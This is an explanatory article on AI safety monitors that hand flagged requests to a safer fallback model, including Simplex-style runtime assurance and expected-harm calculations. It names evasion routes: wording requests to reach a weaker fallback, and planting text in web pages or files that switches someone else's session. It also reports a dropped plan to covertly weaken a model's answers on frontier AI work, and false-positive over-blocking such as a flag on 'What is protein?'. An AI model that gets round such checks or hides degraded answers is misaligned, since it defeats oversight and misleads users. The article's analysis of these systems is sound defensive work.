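# Substituting a safer model's answer when a primary model's output is rejected

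## What happens when an answer is rejected

AI developers run automated safety checks on what users ask their language models and on what the models write. When a check flags either one, the oldest response is to refuse. Some systems now use substitution instead, in which a second model that the developer considers safer for that case answers the user. OpenAI began testing substitution for emotionally sensitive conversations in September 2025, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. Anthropic built it into Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and has kept it in later versions, including Fable 5.2.

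Such a system has four parts. The primary model is the one the user asked for, and it answers by default. The check is a classifier or monitor, usually a smaller, separate AI system, that examines a request or an output and flags it if it should not pass. The fallback model is a safer model that can answer instead. The deferral rule determines, case by case, which model's answer the user gets.

In the simplest design, any flag sends the request to the fallback model, so the check also serves as the deferral rule. The two become separate when the system handles different kinds of flags differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a check that returns a verdict, a main policy category, a confidence score for that category and any other categories that apply. An application can then block a prompt flagged with high confidence as cyber abuse, but send a less certain flag, such as one for regulated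 professional advice, to a stronger classifier or a human. Anthropic's rule for the Fable models also depends on the category. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are not sent to any model.

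### Two requests, five outcomes

"Can you survive ovarian cancer?" is a harmless request that the check flagged. It was one of 500 questions that Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered into Fable 5 during its first four days on the market, for *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026). The questions came from HealthSearchQA, a benchmark of health questions that ordinary people type into search engines. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a clear case of a dangerous request, which is building a chain of software exploits (several break-in techniques that work in sequence).

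If the check raises no flag, the user receives the primary model's answer. The person asking about cancer gets the best answer the system can produce, as happened with 236 of the 500 health questions. Delivery is the bad outcome for the exploit request, because the attacker gets the full skill of the strongest available model unless that model declines by itself.

A refusal means that no model gives a substantive answer. Users of OpenAI's products may see the notice "This content can't be shown", according to its help pages. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API also get a refusal by default, unless they set up a fallback. Refusal is the right result for the exploit request, but it leaves the person with the cancer question without information that any medical encyclopedia provides.

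With substitution, the cancer question and the exploit request both go to Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time. Opus 4.8 very probably answers the cancer question well, though Adiniaev and colleagues did not record its answer. It has its own safeguards and may refuse the exploit request, but substitution alone does not stop a dangerous request. If Opus 4.8 does answer, the damage depends on how much a weaker model can contribute to an attack.

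In editing, a safer model repairs the primary model's rejected answer. If a draft about ovarian cancer contained one objectionable passage, the safer model could remove it and keep the rest. Less of a draft exploit could be kept, because little would remain without the working code beyond general advice on patching. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a very small model on the user's device writes the opening words of each answer and a far larger model in the cloud continues from there. On 80 prompts that a model should not answer directly, the small model refused 31 by itself. The large model steered 33 of the other 49 to a harmless ending but failed to do so for the remaining 16.

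The remaining outcome is referral to a human. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and to block the action if no reviewer is available. A reviewer can establish whether the person making the exploit request has the owner's permission to attack the system, as professional testers do, which can't be determined from the request's wording. A reviewer would also quickly approve the cancer question, but few chatbot users would tolerate the wait for a review.

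### Before, during or after the output

A check can act at three moments. The first is before the primary model has written anything, when the check reads the request. Besides the user's last message, the checks on Fable read stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Stepping in at this point takes the least computation and happens before any harmful text exists, but the check has to predict what the primary model would have written.

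The wording of a request can be weak evidence of intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details on igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that was slightly more suggestive of bad intent. o3 made this judgment itself, with no separate check, but any check based only on the request has the same problem.

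A check can also read the answer as the model writes it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a rival system, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that learns to find the earliest word fragment at which a response turns unsafe, whereas its own method forecasts from the partial text whether harm is coming. Other checks examine the model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that needs little compute, screens all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The weakness of stopping an answer midway is that the user is left with part of it. Adiniaev and colleagues found the halted answers more clinically worrying than the rerouted ones, since a medical answer that stops in mid-sentence may lack the qualification that was about to follow.

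Finally, a check can run on the finished output. The decision is then based on the whole text rather than on a guess about what the model will write, but the user sees nothing until both the writing and the checking are done. That delay matters in products that show text as it is generated.

Much of what people call rejecting an answer is rejecting a request. In the health study, the check flagged 243 of the 500 questions before any answer text appeared and cut off another 21 answers partway through, so 92% of the interventions came before there was an answer to reject. In those cases, there is no draft to edit, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the primary model's answer would have been harmful.

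### Other reasons a second model may answer

Safety substitution can look the same to a user as other arrangements, most commonly routing for cost or difficulty. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) formalises a cascade in which a rule at each stage determines whether to use the current model's result or to gather more information and defer to the next, more powerful model. Such a cascade passes work on because it is hard, whereas safety substitution does so because the work looks dangerous, and usually passes it to a weaker model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* also describes routing that doesn't depend on a safety flag. The router picks a model by the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit wish of the user, and it switches to smaller "mini" models once a user reaches a usage limit.

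The same router can serve both purposes. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. This counts as substitution even though the fallback model reasons more carefully and is not the weaker model.

Switching models during an outage is a separate matter again. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for developers, is strict on this point: only a decline by a safety classifier triggers the fallback. If the primary model is overloaded or fails with a server error, the developer gets the error back. (An overloaded fallback model has a different effect: the original refusal stands, so heavy traffic can turn substitutions into refusals.)

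The closest alternative does without a second model. Yuan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to produce what they call safe-completions, answers that help as far as the safety policy allows. During training each answer receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A general but permitted answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the general answer when the detailed one would break the policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a similar aim but avoids retraining by steering a model to include explanations and constructive alternatives in its refusals.

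With a single cautious model, the strongest model still works on the permissible part of the question. But if its caution fails, it could reveal any dangerous knowledge it has, while a less capable fallback model has less such knowledge to reveal. A developer can also combine the two approaches by training both models to be cautious and keeping the check.

### False positives and missed cases

A check can mistakenly flag something harmless, which is a false positive, or let something dangerous through, which is a missed case. The invented counts below show why users tend to notice mostly false positives. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and 50 are dangerous. The check catches 96% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

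| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 199 (false positives) | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Dangerous | 48 | 2 (missed cases) | 50 |
| Total | 247 | 9,753 | 10,000 |

This check is right about 98% of the time, but four out of five of its flags fall on harmless requests because harmless requests are so much more common. Suppose the developer makes the check stricter, so that it catches one of the two missed cases but wrongly flags 4% of harmless requests instead of 2%. It then produces 199 more false positives for one extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case could be and on what happens to the people whose requests are wrongly flagged.

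Anthropic deliberately set the checks on Fable 5 to fire on some requests that it knew were probably benign. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it wider than in any earlier launch. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

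Whether a flag like that is a mistake depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the area the check is meant to cover. At launch that area included almost all of biology, so the check was arguably working as designed when it flagged the ovarian cancer question. For the person asking, the flag was still a false positive, and harmlessness is the better test for measuring how much the system hinders its users. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology check on a narrower set of rules, partly to help people with everyday health questions. It reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own testing, so Fable may well answer the cancer question today.

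### Why developers substitute, and at what price

The case for substitution rests mainly on those false positives. Substitution gives the 199 people in the table an answer from a good model, though not the best one, whereas refusal gives them nothing. Anthropic argued at launch that a reply from Opus 4.8 was "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is plausible for most questions, though the company offered no measurement of it. Because a wrong flag does less harm to the user, the developer can also release a model sooner with a crude, broad check and refine it later. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise biology check would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. However, a developer also has less reason to hurry to remove false positives when their consequences are milder.

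However, substitution has three drawbacks, one of which is lost usefulness. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so a substitution in the middle of a long programming job probably reduces usefulness more than one on a quick factual question.

The fallback path also gives people something new to exploit. A user might deliberately word a request to reach the fallback model if it is easier to persuade on some topic. Because the checks cover web pages and files as well as messages, a third party could in principle plant text that switches someone else's session to the weaker model.

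The last is uncertainty about which model answered. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran Fable 5 with its fallback switched on and found that 27.6% of 801 trials contained at least one response from the fallback model. Its scores therefore describe the combined product, not Fable 5 alone. Ordinary users may know even less. When ChatGPT's safety router began switching models in 2025, it switched message by message and without a notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the chatbot would tell users which model was answering if they asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Anthropic labels Fable's substituted answers, but at launch it made an exception for requests about developing frontier AI models. Fable would still answer those requests, but hidden adjustments would make its answers less effective, according to the launch text quoted in Interconnects'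 *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Users objected so strongly that Anthropic dropped the plan within days and visibly sent those requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

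## What makes the second model safer

When Anthropic sends a flagged request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, it treats Opus 4.8 as the safer model for that request. A model can be safer in at least three ways. It is safer by capability if it cannot do the dangerous thing well even if it tries. It is safer by training if its developer has trained it to handle that kind of case more carefully. It is safer by verification if people have tested it more thoroughly than the primary model, or have proved something about its behavior.

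A model can be safer in one of these senses and less safe in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a behavioural audit in which AI models play users who try to draw out bad behaviour, and another AI model scores the replies. Anthropic audited Opus 5 alone and the full product, in which a check can pass requests to Opus 4.8. The full product did worse on several measures, including willingness to help with forbidden cyberattacks. Opus 5 behaves better than Opus 4.8, so each substitution gives the request to a model that is slightly more willing to help with it. Anthropic still considers the full product safer, because Opus 4.8 is much less capable and so its help is less useful to an attacker. That is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it, because at such low scores it mostly measures willingness and not how much the help would achieve.

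A less capable model is safer only when an answer would take skill to be dangerous. It is more likely to give the person asking about ovarian cancer wrong medical information. Lower capability doesn't protect someone in acute distress either, which is presumably why ChatGPT's safety router picks a slower reasoning model and not a weaker one. Testing helps the developer judge how far to trust a model but doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a thoroughly tested model may still have known faults.

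Opus 4.8 is a safer model than Fable 5 almost entirely because it is less capable. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model underlying Fable 5 misbehaved at a low rate, similar to that of Opus 4.8, so training explains little of the difference. Opus 4.8 didn't have a much longer track record either, since Anthropic published its system card in May 2026, a month before Fable 5 came out. According to that card, Opus 4.8, which now serves as the fallback for hacking requests, was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber evaluations when tested without safeguards.

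### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have taken verification furthest. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one is about to cause trouble. Crenshaw (2008) summarized it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of a faster, more complicated one. They let the fast program try first, allowing it to rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A timer stops it if it takes too long, and a quick check confirms that its result is in order. If the fast program fails or runs late, the slow one sorts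 the list instead, so the output is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

This works because it is easy to check whether a list is in order. A flight computer often can't tell whether a steering command is correct, so Sha instead tests whether the aircraft, after carrying out the command, would still be in a state that the simple controller could handle. If so, the command can go ahead even if it is a poor one. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while the secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

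*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the definitions that make this exact. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states are a smaller set, $\mathcal{R}$, chosen so that the simple controller, starting anywhere in $\mathcal{R}$, keeps the system in $\mathcal{R}$ from then on. Write $x$ for the current state, $u_C(x)$ and $u_S(x)$ for the commands of the complex and simple controllers, and $f(x,u)$ for the state one control step later. The requirement on the simple controller is then

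$$x \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, u_S(x)) \in \mathcal{R}$$

and the switching condition is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_C(x) & \text{if } f(x, u_C(x)) \in \mathcal{R} \\ u_S(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To prove safety, suppose the system starts in $\mathcal{R}$. If the complex controller's command passes the test, the next state is in $\mathcal{R}$ because that is what the test checks. If it fails, the simple controller acts, and the next state is in $\mathcal{R}$ because of the requirement above. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves $\mathcal{R}$. The proof doesn't depend on how good the complex controller is.

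It matters that $\mathcal{R}$ is smaller than the admissible set. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo points out that braking just before a car hits a wall won't prevent the collision. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. Every distance below 40 metres is therefore unrecoverable, although the car hasn't hit anything yet. Suppose each command lasts one second and the complex controller keeps commanding the car to hold its speed. At 70 metres from the wall the command passes, because the car will be 50 metres away a second later. At 50 metres the same command would bring the car to 30 metres, so the simple controller brakes at once and the car stops with 10 metres to spare.

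For many real systems, engineers compute the recoverable region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity somewhat like energy that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. The function defines an ellipsoid in the space of possible states. Once the system is inside the ellipsoid, it stays there and settles towards its target. Engineers look for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the operating limits, since a larger one lets the complex controller operate in more states.

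In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control to the primary controller only after the system has had time to stabilise under the simple controller. The whole guarantee also depends on the simple controller and the decision module running correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design offers no protection if, for example, an operating system fault crashes either of them.

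### What fails for language models

The proof needs a set $\mathcal{R}$, and nobody has one for language models. An engineer can write an aircraft's limits as inequalities about speed, height and angle. There is no such formula for a harmful answer, and the same paragraph about a virus may help a student or a terrorist. Even in control engineering, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that how engineers characterise the recoverable region limits the switching logic they can derive. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems, and accepts a weaker standard for that reason. Conventional shields enforce formal constraints on a system's state, but the gate's judgement about what a change means is probabilistic and depends on good calibration.

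The prediction step also fails, because no equation predicts what a user will do with an answer the way one predicts a car's position a second from now. The problem is worse for agents, which act on the world through tools. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list at design time all the ways an agent might fail, so testing alone cannot give the assurance that safety-critical uses demand. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) attributes these failures to deviations in probabilistic reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors, and treats adapting Simplex-style methods as an open question.

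The backup doesn't meet its requirement either, because nobody has proved that Opus 4.8, starting from a flagged conversation, will keep every later answer harmless. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, yet a fallback model usually reads the same conversation as the primary model, including any text written to mislead it. Switching models also can't undo some errors, such as showing a user working exploit code. Finally, users may search for requests that the fallback model handles badly, a problem that a car's brakes don't face with the car's momentum.

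The idea of separating the strong component from whatever decides whether its output may take effect still applies. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice to industrial plants, borrows that separation but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees.

Engineers disagree about how much proof a backup needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. The backup in Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, is comparatively easy to verify because it is a simple, predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues took the second approach and proved that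 checks at run time can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

That second approach is closer to what AI developers can do, since they can't verify a fallback model in advance but can check what it writes. The check would be fallible, so the proof would not apply.

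There is also a difference in what happens if nobody takes over. An aircraft has to keep flying, so Simplex needs a backup controller to stay safe at all. A chatbot can refuse. Against misuse, the protection comes from withholding the primary model's answer, and the fallback model then restores some usefulness at some cost in safety. (Refusal is less safe for a person in crisis, who may come to harm if no model answers.)

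### The safety argument and its premises

Without a proof, the case for substitution rests on three premises that a developer has to support with evidence:

1. The check catches the dangerous cases.
2. The fallback model is safe on those cases, and not merely on average.
3. The handover adds no danger of its own.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the primary model would help with all of them. The check catches 18. The fallback model gives harmful help on 10% of those 18, or 1.8 harmful answers on average.

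| | From the 2 missed requests | From the 18 flagged requests | Expected harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Substitution | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In general, with $n$ harmful requests, a check that catches a share $c$ of them, a primary model that helps with a share $p$ of those it misses and a fallback model that helps with a share $q$ of those it catches, the expected number of harmful answers is

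$$H = n\,[(1-c)\,p + c\,q]$$

In this example, substitution leaves 20 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.8 harmful answers. It removes 81% of them, compared with 90% for refusal. That is 1.8 more harmful answers than refusal leaves, but everyone whose harmless request triggered the check gets an answer.

The second premise is easy to get wrong because a model can have a high overall safety rate and still fail often on the requests the check sends it. Suppose the same fallback model answered all 10,000 requests, helped with 10% of the 20 harmful ones and never did harm otherwise. It would give 2 harmful answers, so a developer could truthfully report that 99.98% of its answers were safe. But the check selects the difficult requests, and the model's 10% failure rate on harmful ones is 500 times its overall rate. If the fallback model shared the primary model's blind spots and helped with half of the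 flagged harmful requests, the total number of harmful answers would rise from 3.8 to 11.

If the check caught 19 harmful requests instead of 18, the expected number of harmful answers would fall to 2.9. Halving the fallback model's failure rate to 5% would have the same effect.

So far the count treats all harmful answers as equally bad, so it ignores the safety gained when the fallback model is less capable. Suppose the fallback model helps with every flagged request, but its help does only a tenth as much damage as the primary model's. The total damage is 2 + 18 × 0.1 = 3.8, measured in harmful answers from the primary model. The total would be the same if the fallback model were as capable as the primary model but complied with only one flagged request in ten. If the fallback model does a tenth of the damage and also complies with only 10% of flagged requests, the total is 2.18, close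 to the 2 that would result from refusing them all.

The third premise, which has no term in the formula, covers anything that makes the pair of models more dangerous than either one alone. For example, a primary model could complete the hard part of an exploit before the check stops it, leaving only the easy part for a weaker model.

### The premises applied to Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, and releases Fable 5 to everyone with extra checks. Fable 5 is therefore as capable of hacking as Mythos 5 and differs only in its checks and fallback. Someone who got past the checks would have the abilities of Mythos 5.

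Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations on Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The table compares the results with those for Opus 4.8 and for Opus 5, which came out in July 2026.

| Evaluation, safeguards off | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 10.14 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 80.0% | 79.4% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 13 | 4 | 0 |
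| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced | 83.8% | not run | 78.1% |
| Firefox 147: attempts ending in a working exploit | 88.4% | 52.4% | 8.8% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 47.0% | 33.7% | 24.4% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, when given a known flaw. In OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test, the model has to find new flaws in open-source software without hints and start exploiting them. In CyberGym, it has to trigger an old flaw again from a description. In the Firefox test, it starts from known crashes and has to produce a working exploit. CyScenarioBench covers attacks with several dependent stages.

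(The Opus 5 card gives Opus 4.8 a different OSS-Fuzz result, 38.5% instead of 61.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the later card may have printed the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 failed.)

Fable 5 has no column because Anthropic didn't report separate scores for it. Anthropic reasons that the checks fire consistently across all the cyber evaluations it ran, so Opus 4.8 answers instead and Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. The similar performance is an inference, but there is good evidence that the checks fire consistently. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%) on ExploitBench, and Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyber tasks with the checks on. These tests didn't include attempts to evade the checks, so they are stronger evidence for ordinary requests than for determined attackers. Anthropic describes bypassing the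 checks as extremely difficult but not impossible.

How well the second premise holds depends on the kind of attack. Opus 4.8 produced a working Firefox exploit about a tenth as often as Mythos 5, so it is much safer for exploit building because it is less capable. On CyberGym, it did 93% as well as Mythos 5. If that ratio reflected real damage, and Opus 4.8 helped with every flagged request, the total in the worked example would be about 18.8 out of 20, and substitution would achieve almost nothing. The real figure is surely lower, because benchmark scores are a poor measure of damage and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. But for CyberGym-like tasks, such as triggering a known flaw, the gap in ability is small, so those safeguards have to provide most of the protection.

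The third premise has the least evidence. On ExploitBench, the checks flagged an attempt after an average of 27 of the 300 permitted turns. By then an agent may have read the code, written test programs and ruled out dead ends. Anthropic's launch test doesn't show what Opus 4.8 could do with that material, because Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged responses instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.8 scores in the table don't show it either, because Opus 4.8 did all the work itself in those tests.

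Anthropic tested the whole system in a smaller set of about 440 audit investigations on Fable 5, with the checks and fallback switched on. All the scenarios were meant to elicit misuse. Requests fell back to an Opus model in over half of the conversations, and Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 or other recent models. This is some evidence that handovers don't make behaviour worse. However, the AI investigator could take at most 50 actions, and the audit scored conduct rather than how much an attacker would gain from the two models' combined work.

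### Why the fallback model depends on the topic

At launch Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for both cybersecurity and biology, and within days it did the same for frontier AI development. When Opus 5 arrived, the company had to decide separately for each subject whether the new model was weak enough to take over. The current arrangement, as Anthropic describes it for the Fable models and as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes it for the Opus models, looks like this:

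| Primary model | Biology and chemistry | Offensive cybersecurity | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | no fallback | Opus 4.8 | no fallback |

The middle column follows from the cyber scores. Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 and produced working Firefox exploits six times as often as Opus 4.8. Using it as the fallback for hacking requests would restore much of the ability that the check is meant to withhold. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations. Even so, Opus 4.8 is the better fallback for these requests because it is weaker at hacking than Opus 5.

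In biology, Anthropic worries about a different ability. It distinguishes between helping someone with basic training make a known weapon and replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It concluded that Mythos 5 doesn't reach the second level, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists were each paired with a specialist in using AI, and each team planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams led by general microbiologists beat all three teams led by plant disease specialists. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise. Anthropic responded with a broad biology check on Fable 5.

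Anthropic judges Opus 5 further from that level because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long, real-world research tasks that could lead to new discoveries. Opus 5 can therefore take Fable's flagged biology requests, and people whose requests are harmless get a better answer than Opus 4.8 would give. The evidence is less clear-cut than it is for hacking, because Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology and chemistry tests and slightly beat it on some. The choice therefore relies on other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger.

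It is less clear why Opus 5 is safer for frontier AI development. Anthropic is concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, yet it describes Opus 5's AI research abilities as comparable to Mythos 5's. The check covers only a few tasks, such as designing AI chips and building systems for training across many machines. Opus 5 may be weaker at those specific tasks, but if it isn't, substituting it withholds very little help.

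Opus 5 needs its own checks, partly because people can choose it directly. Without them, anyone who wanted its hacking skills could skip Fable. Its cyber check resembles Fable's but lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Opus 5 may be weak enough in biology to answer questions about advanced research safely, but Anthropic treats it as able to help with known weapons and screens for those requests.

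A conversation can also change subject after a substitution. In Claude's apps, the fallback model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If a biology question moved a user from Fable to Opus 5 and the user later asked for an exploit, Opus 5's own check would have to catch that request and pass it to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8's safety systems also block the request, no other model takes over. The user can then only reword it or, for legitimate defensive work, apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions.

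## When to hand over

A developer can choose whether to deliver the primary model's output, substitute the safer model's answer, or refuse by comparing the expected loss from each. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but the risks that go into it are hard to estimate.

### Three bands of risk

For a single request, let $p$ and $q$ be the chances that the primary and fallback models' answers lead to harm. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the usefulness of those answers, and let $L$ be the severity of the harm. A refusal has no usefulness, and we assume for now that it does no harm.

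| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver the primary model's answer | $u_1 - pL$ |
| Substitute the fallback model's answer | $u_2 - qL$ |
| Refuse | $0$ |

Substitution beats delivery when $u_2 - qL > u_1 - pL$, which rearranges to

$$(p - q)L > u_1 - u_2.$$

The left side is the expected harm that the switch avoids, and the right side is the usefulness it gives up. Refusal beats substitution when

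$$qL > u_2.$$

(Refusal also has to beat delivery, which requires $pL > u_1$. That follows automatically when the fallback model is much safer than the primary model, but not when the two are about equally risky.)

Suppose the primary model's answer is worth 1 and the fallback model's is worth 0.8. Suppose also that one harm cancels out the value of 1,000 good answers from the primary model, and that the fallback model is a tenth as likely to cause it, so $L = 1{,}000$ and $q = p/10$. Substitution is better than delivery when $0.9p \times 1{,}000 > 0.2$, which means $p$ is above about 0.022%, or 1 in 4,500. Refusal is better than substitution when $100p > 0.8$, which means $p$ is above 0.8%, or 1 in 125.

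Without a fallback model, the same system would deliver the primary model's answer up to a risk of 0.1% and refuse above that. The fallback model replaces some of those refusals, but also some of the answers that would have been delivered. When the risk is between 0.1% and 0.8%, users get an answer instead of a refusal. When it is between 0.022% and 0.1%, they get a slightly worse answer than they would have had.

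The bands move when the fallback model changes:

| Case | Deliver below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.022% | 0.8% |
| More useful fallback ($u_2 = 0.95$) | 0.0056% | 0.95% |
| Safer fallback ($q = p/100$) | 0.020% | 8% |
| More useful but riskier fallback ($u_2 = 0.95$, $q = p/2$) | 0.010% | 0.19% |
| Harm ten times as costly ($L = 10{,}000$) | 0.0022% | 0.08% |

A more useful fallback model mostly takes over requests that the primary model used to answer, while a safer one mostly takes over requests that the system used to refuse. A fallback that is both more useful and riskier lowers the thresholds for substituting and for refusing, so the system should refuse some requests that it previously passed to the fallback. This fits Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 4.8 as the fallback for hacking requests after the more capable Opus 5 came out.

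Sometimes there is no middle band. If $q = kp$, the lower threshold is $(u_1-u_2)/((1-k)L)$ and the upper one is $u_2/(kL)$. They meet when $k = u_2/u_1$, so substitution can be the best choice only if the fallback model's risk relative to the primary model's is smaller than its relative usefulness. With the numbers above, the fallback must carry less than 80% of the primary model's risk. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known software flaws, Opus 4.8 did 93% as well as Mythos 5. If real risk followed that ratio and Opus 4.8 were 80% as useful, the system should either deliver the primary model's answer or refuse such requests.

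Refusing can also do harm, for example to a person in crisis. If $r$ is the harm from a refusal, the system should refuse only when $qL > u_2 + r$. With $r = 1$, the upper threshold in the example rises from 0.8% to 1.8%.

When Anthropic blocks a category of requests with no fallback, it in effect puts the whole category in the top band.

### From rejecting to deferring

The oldest version of this calculation, in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives the best rule for a single pattern recogniser that may decline to answer, with no second model. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the modern form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the fixed penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the system should answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely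 to be correct. Chow's result assumes that the true probabilities are available. With imperfect estimates, a single threshold may no longer give the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for biology and hacking, even if one check scores both.

Chow's rule also requires the developer to quantify how bad an error is, which they may not be able to do. Selective classification uses a target instead. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the average error on those inputs. The developer can then set a limit on risk and look for the highest coverage that stays within it. For example, they might require that no more than 1 in 100,000 delivered answers be harmful.

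El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a classifier could avoid all errors by rejecting enough inputs. Suppose there is a finite list of candidate rules and one of them is perfect. The classifier keeps every rule that fits all its training examples and answers only when the remaining rules agree. The perfect rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer must be right. The share of inputs it rejects is guaranteed to stay within a limit that shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. If the list is infinite, there may be no such guarantee. For classifiers that separate two groups with a straight line or plane, they found a case where avoiding all errors means rejecting every input.

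The zero-error result requires noise-free labels, but people often disagree about whether a text is harmful. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops that requirement and gives a weaker guarantee. Its classifier can match the best available rule on the inputs it answers, but that rule may make mistakes.

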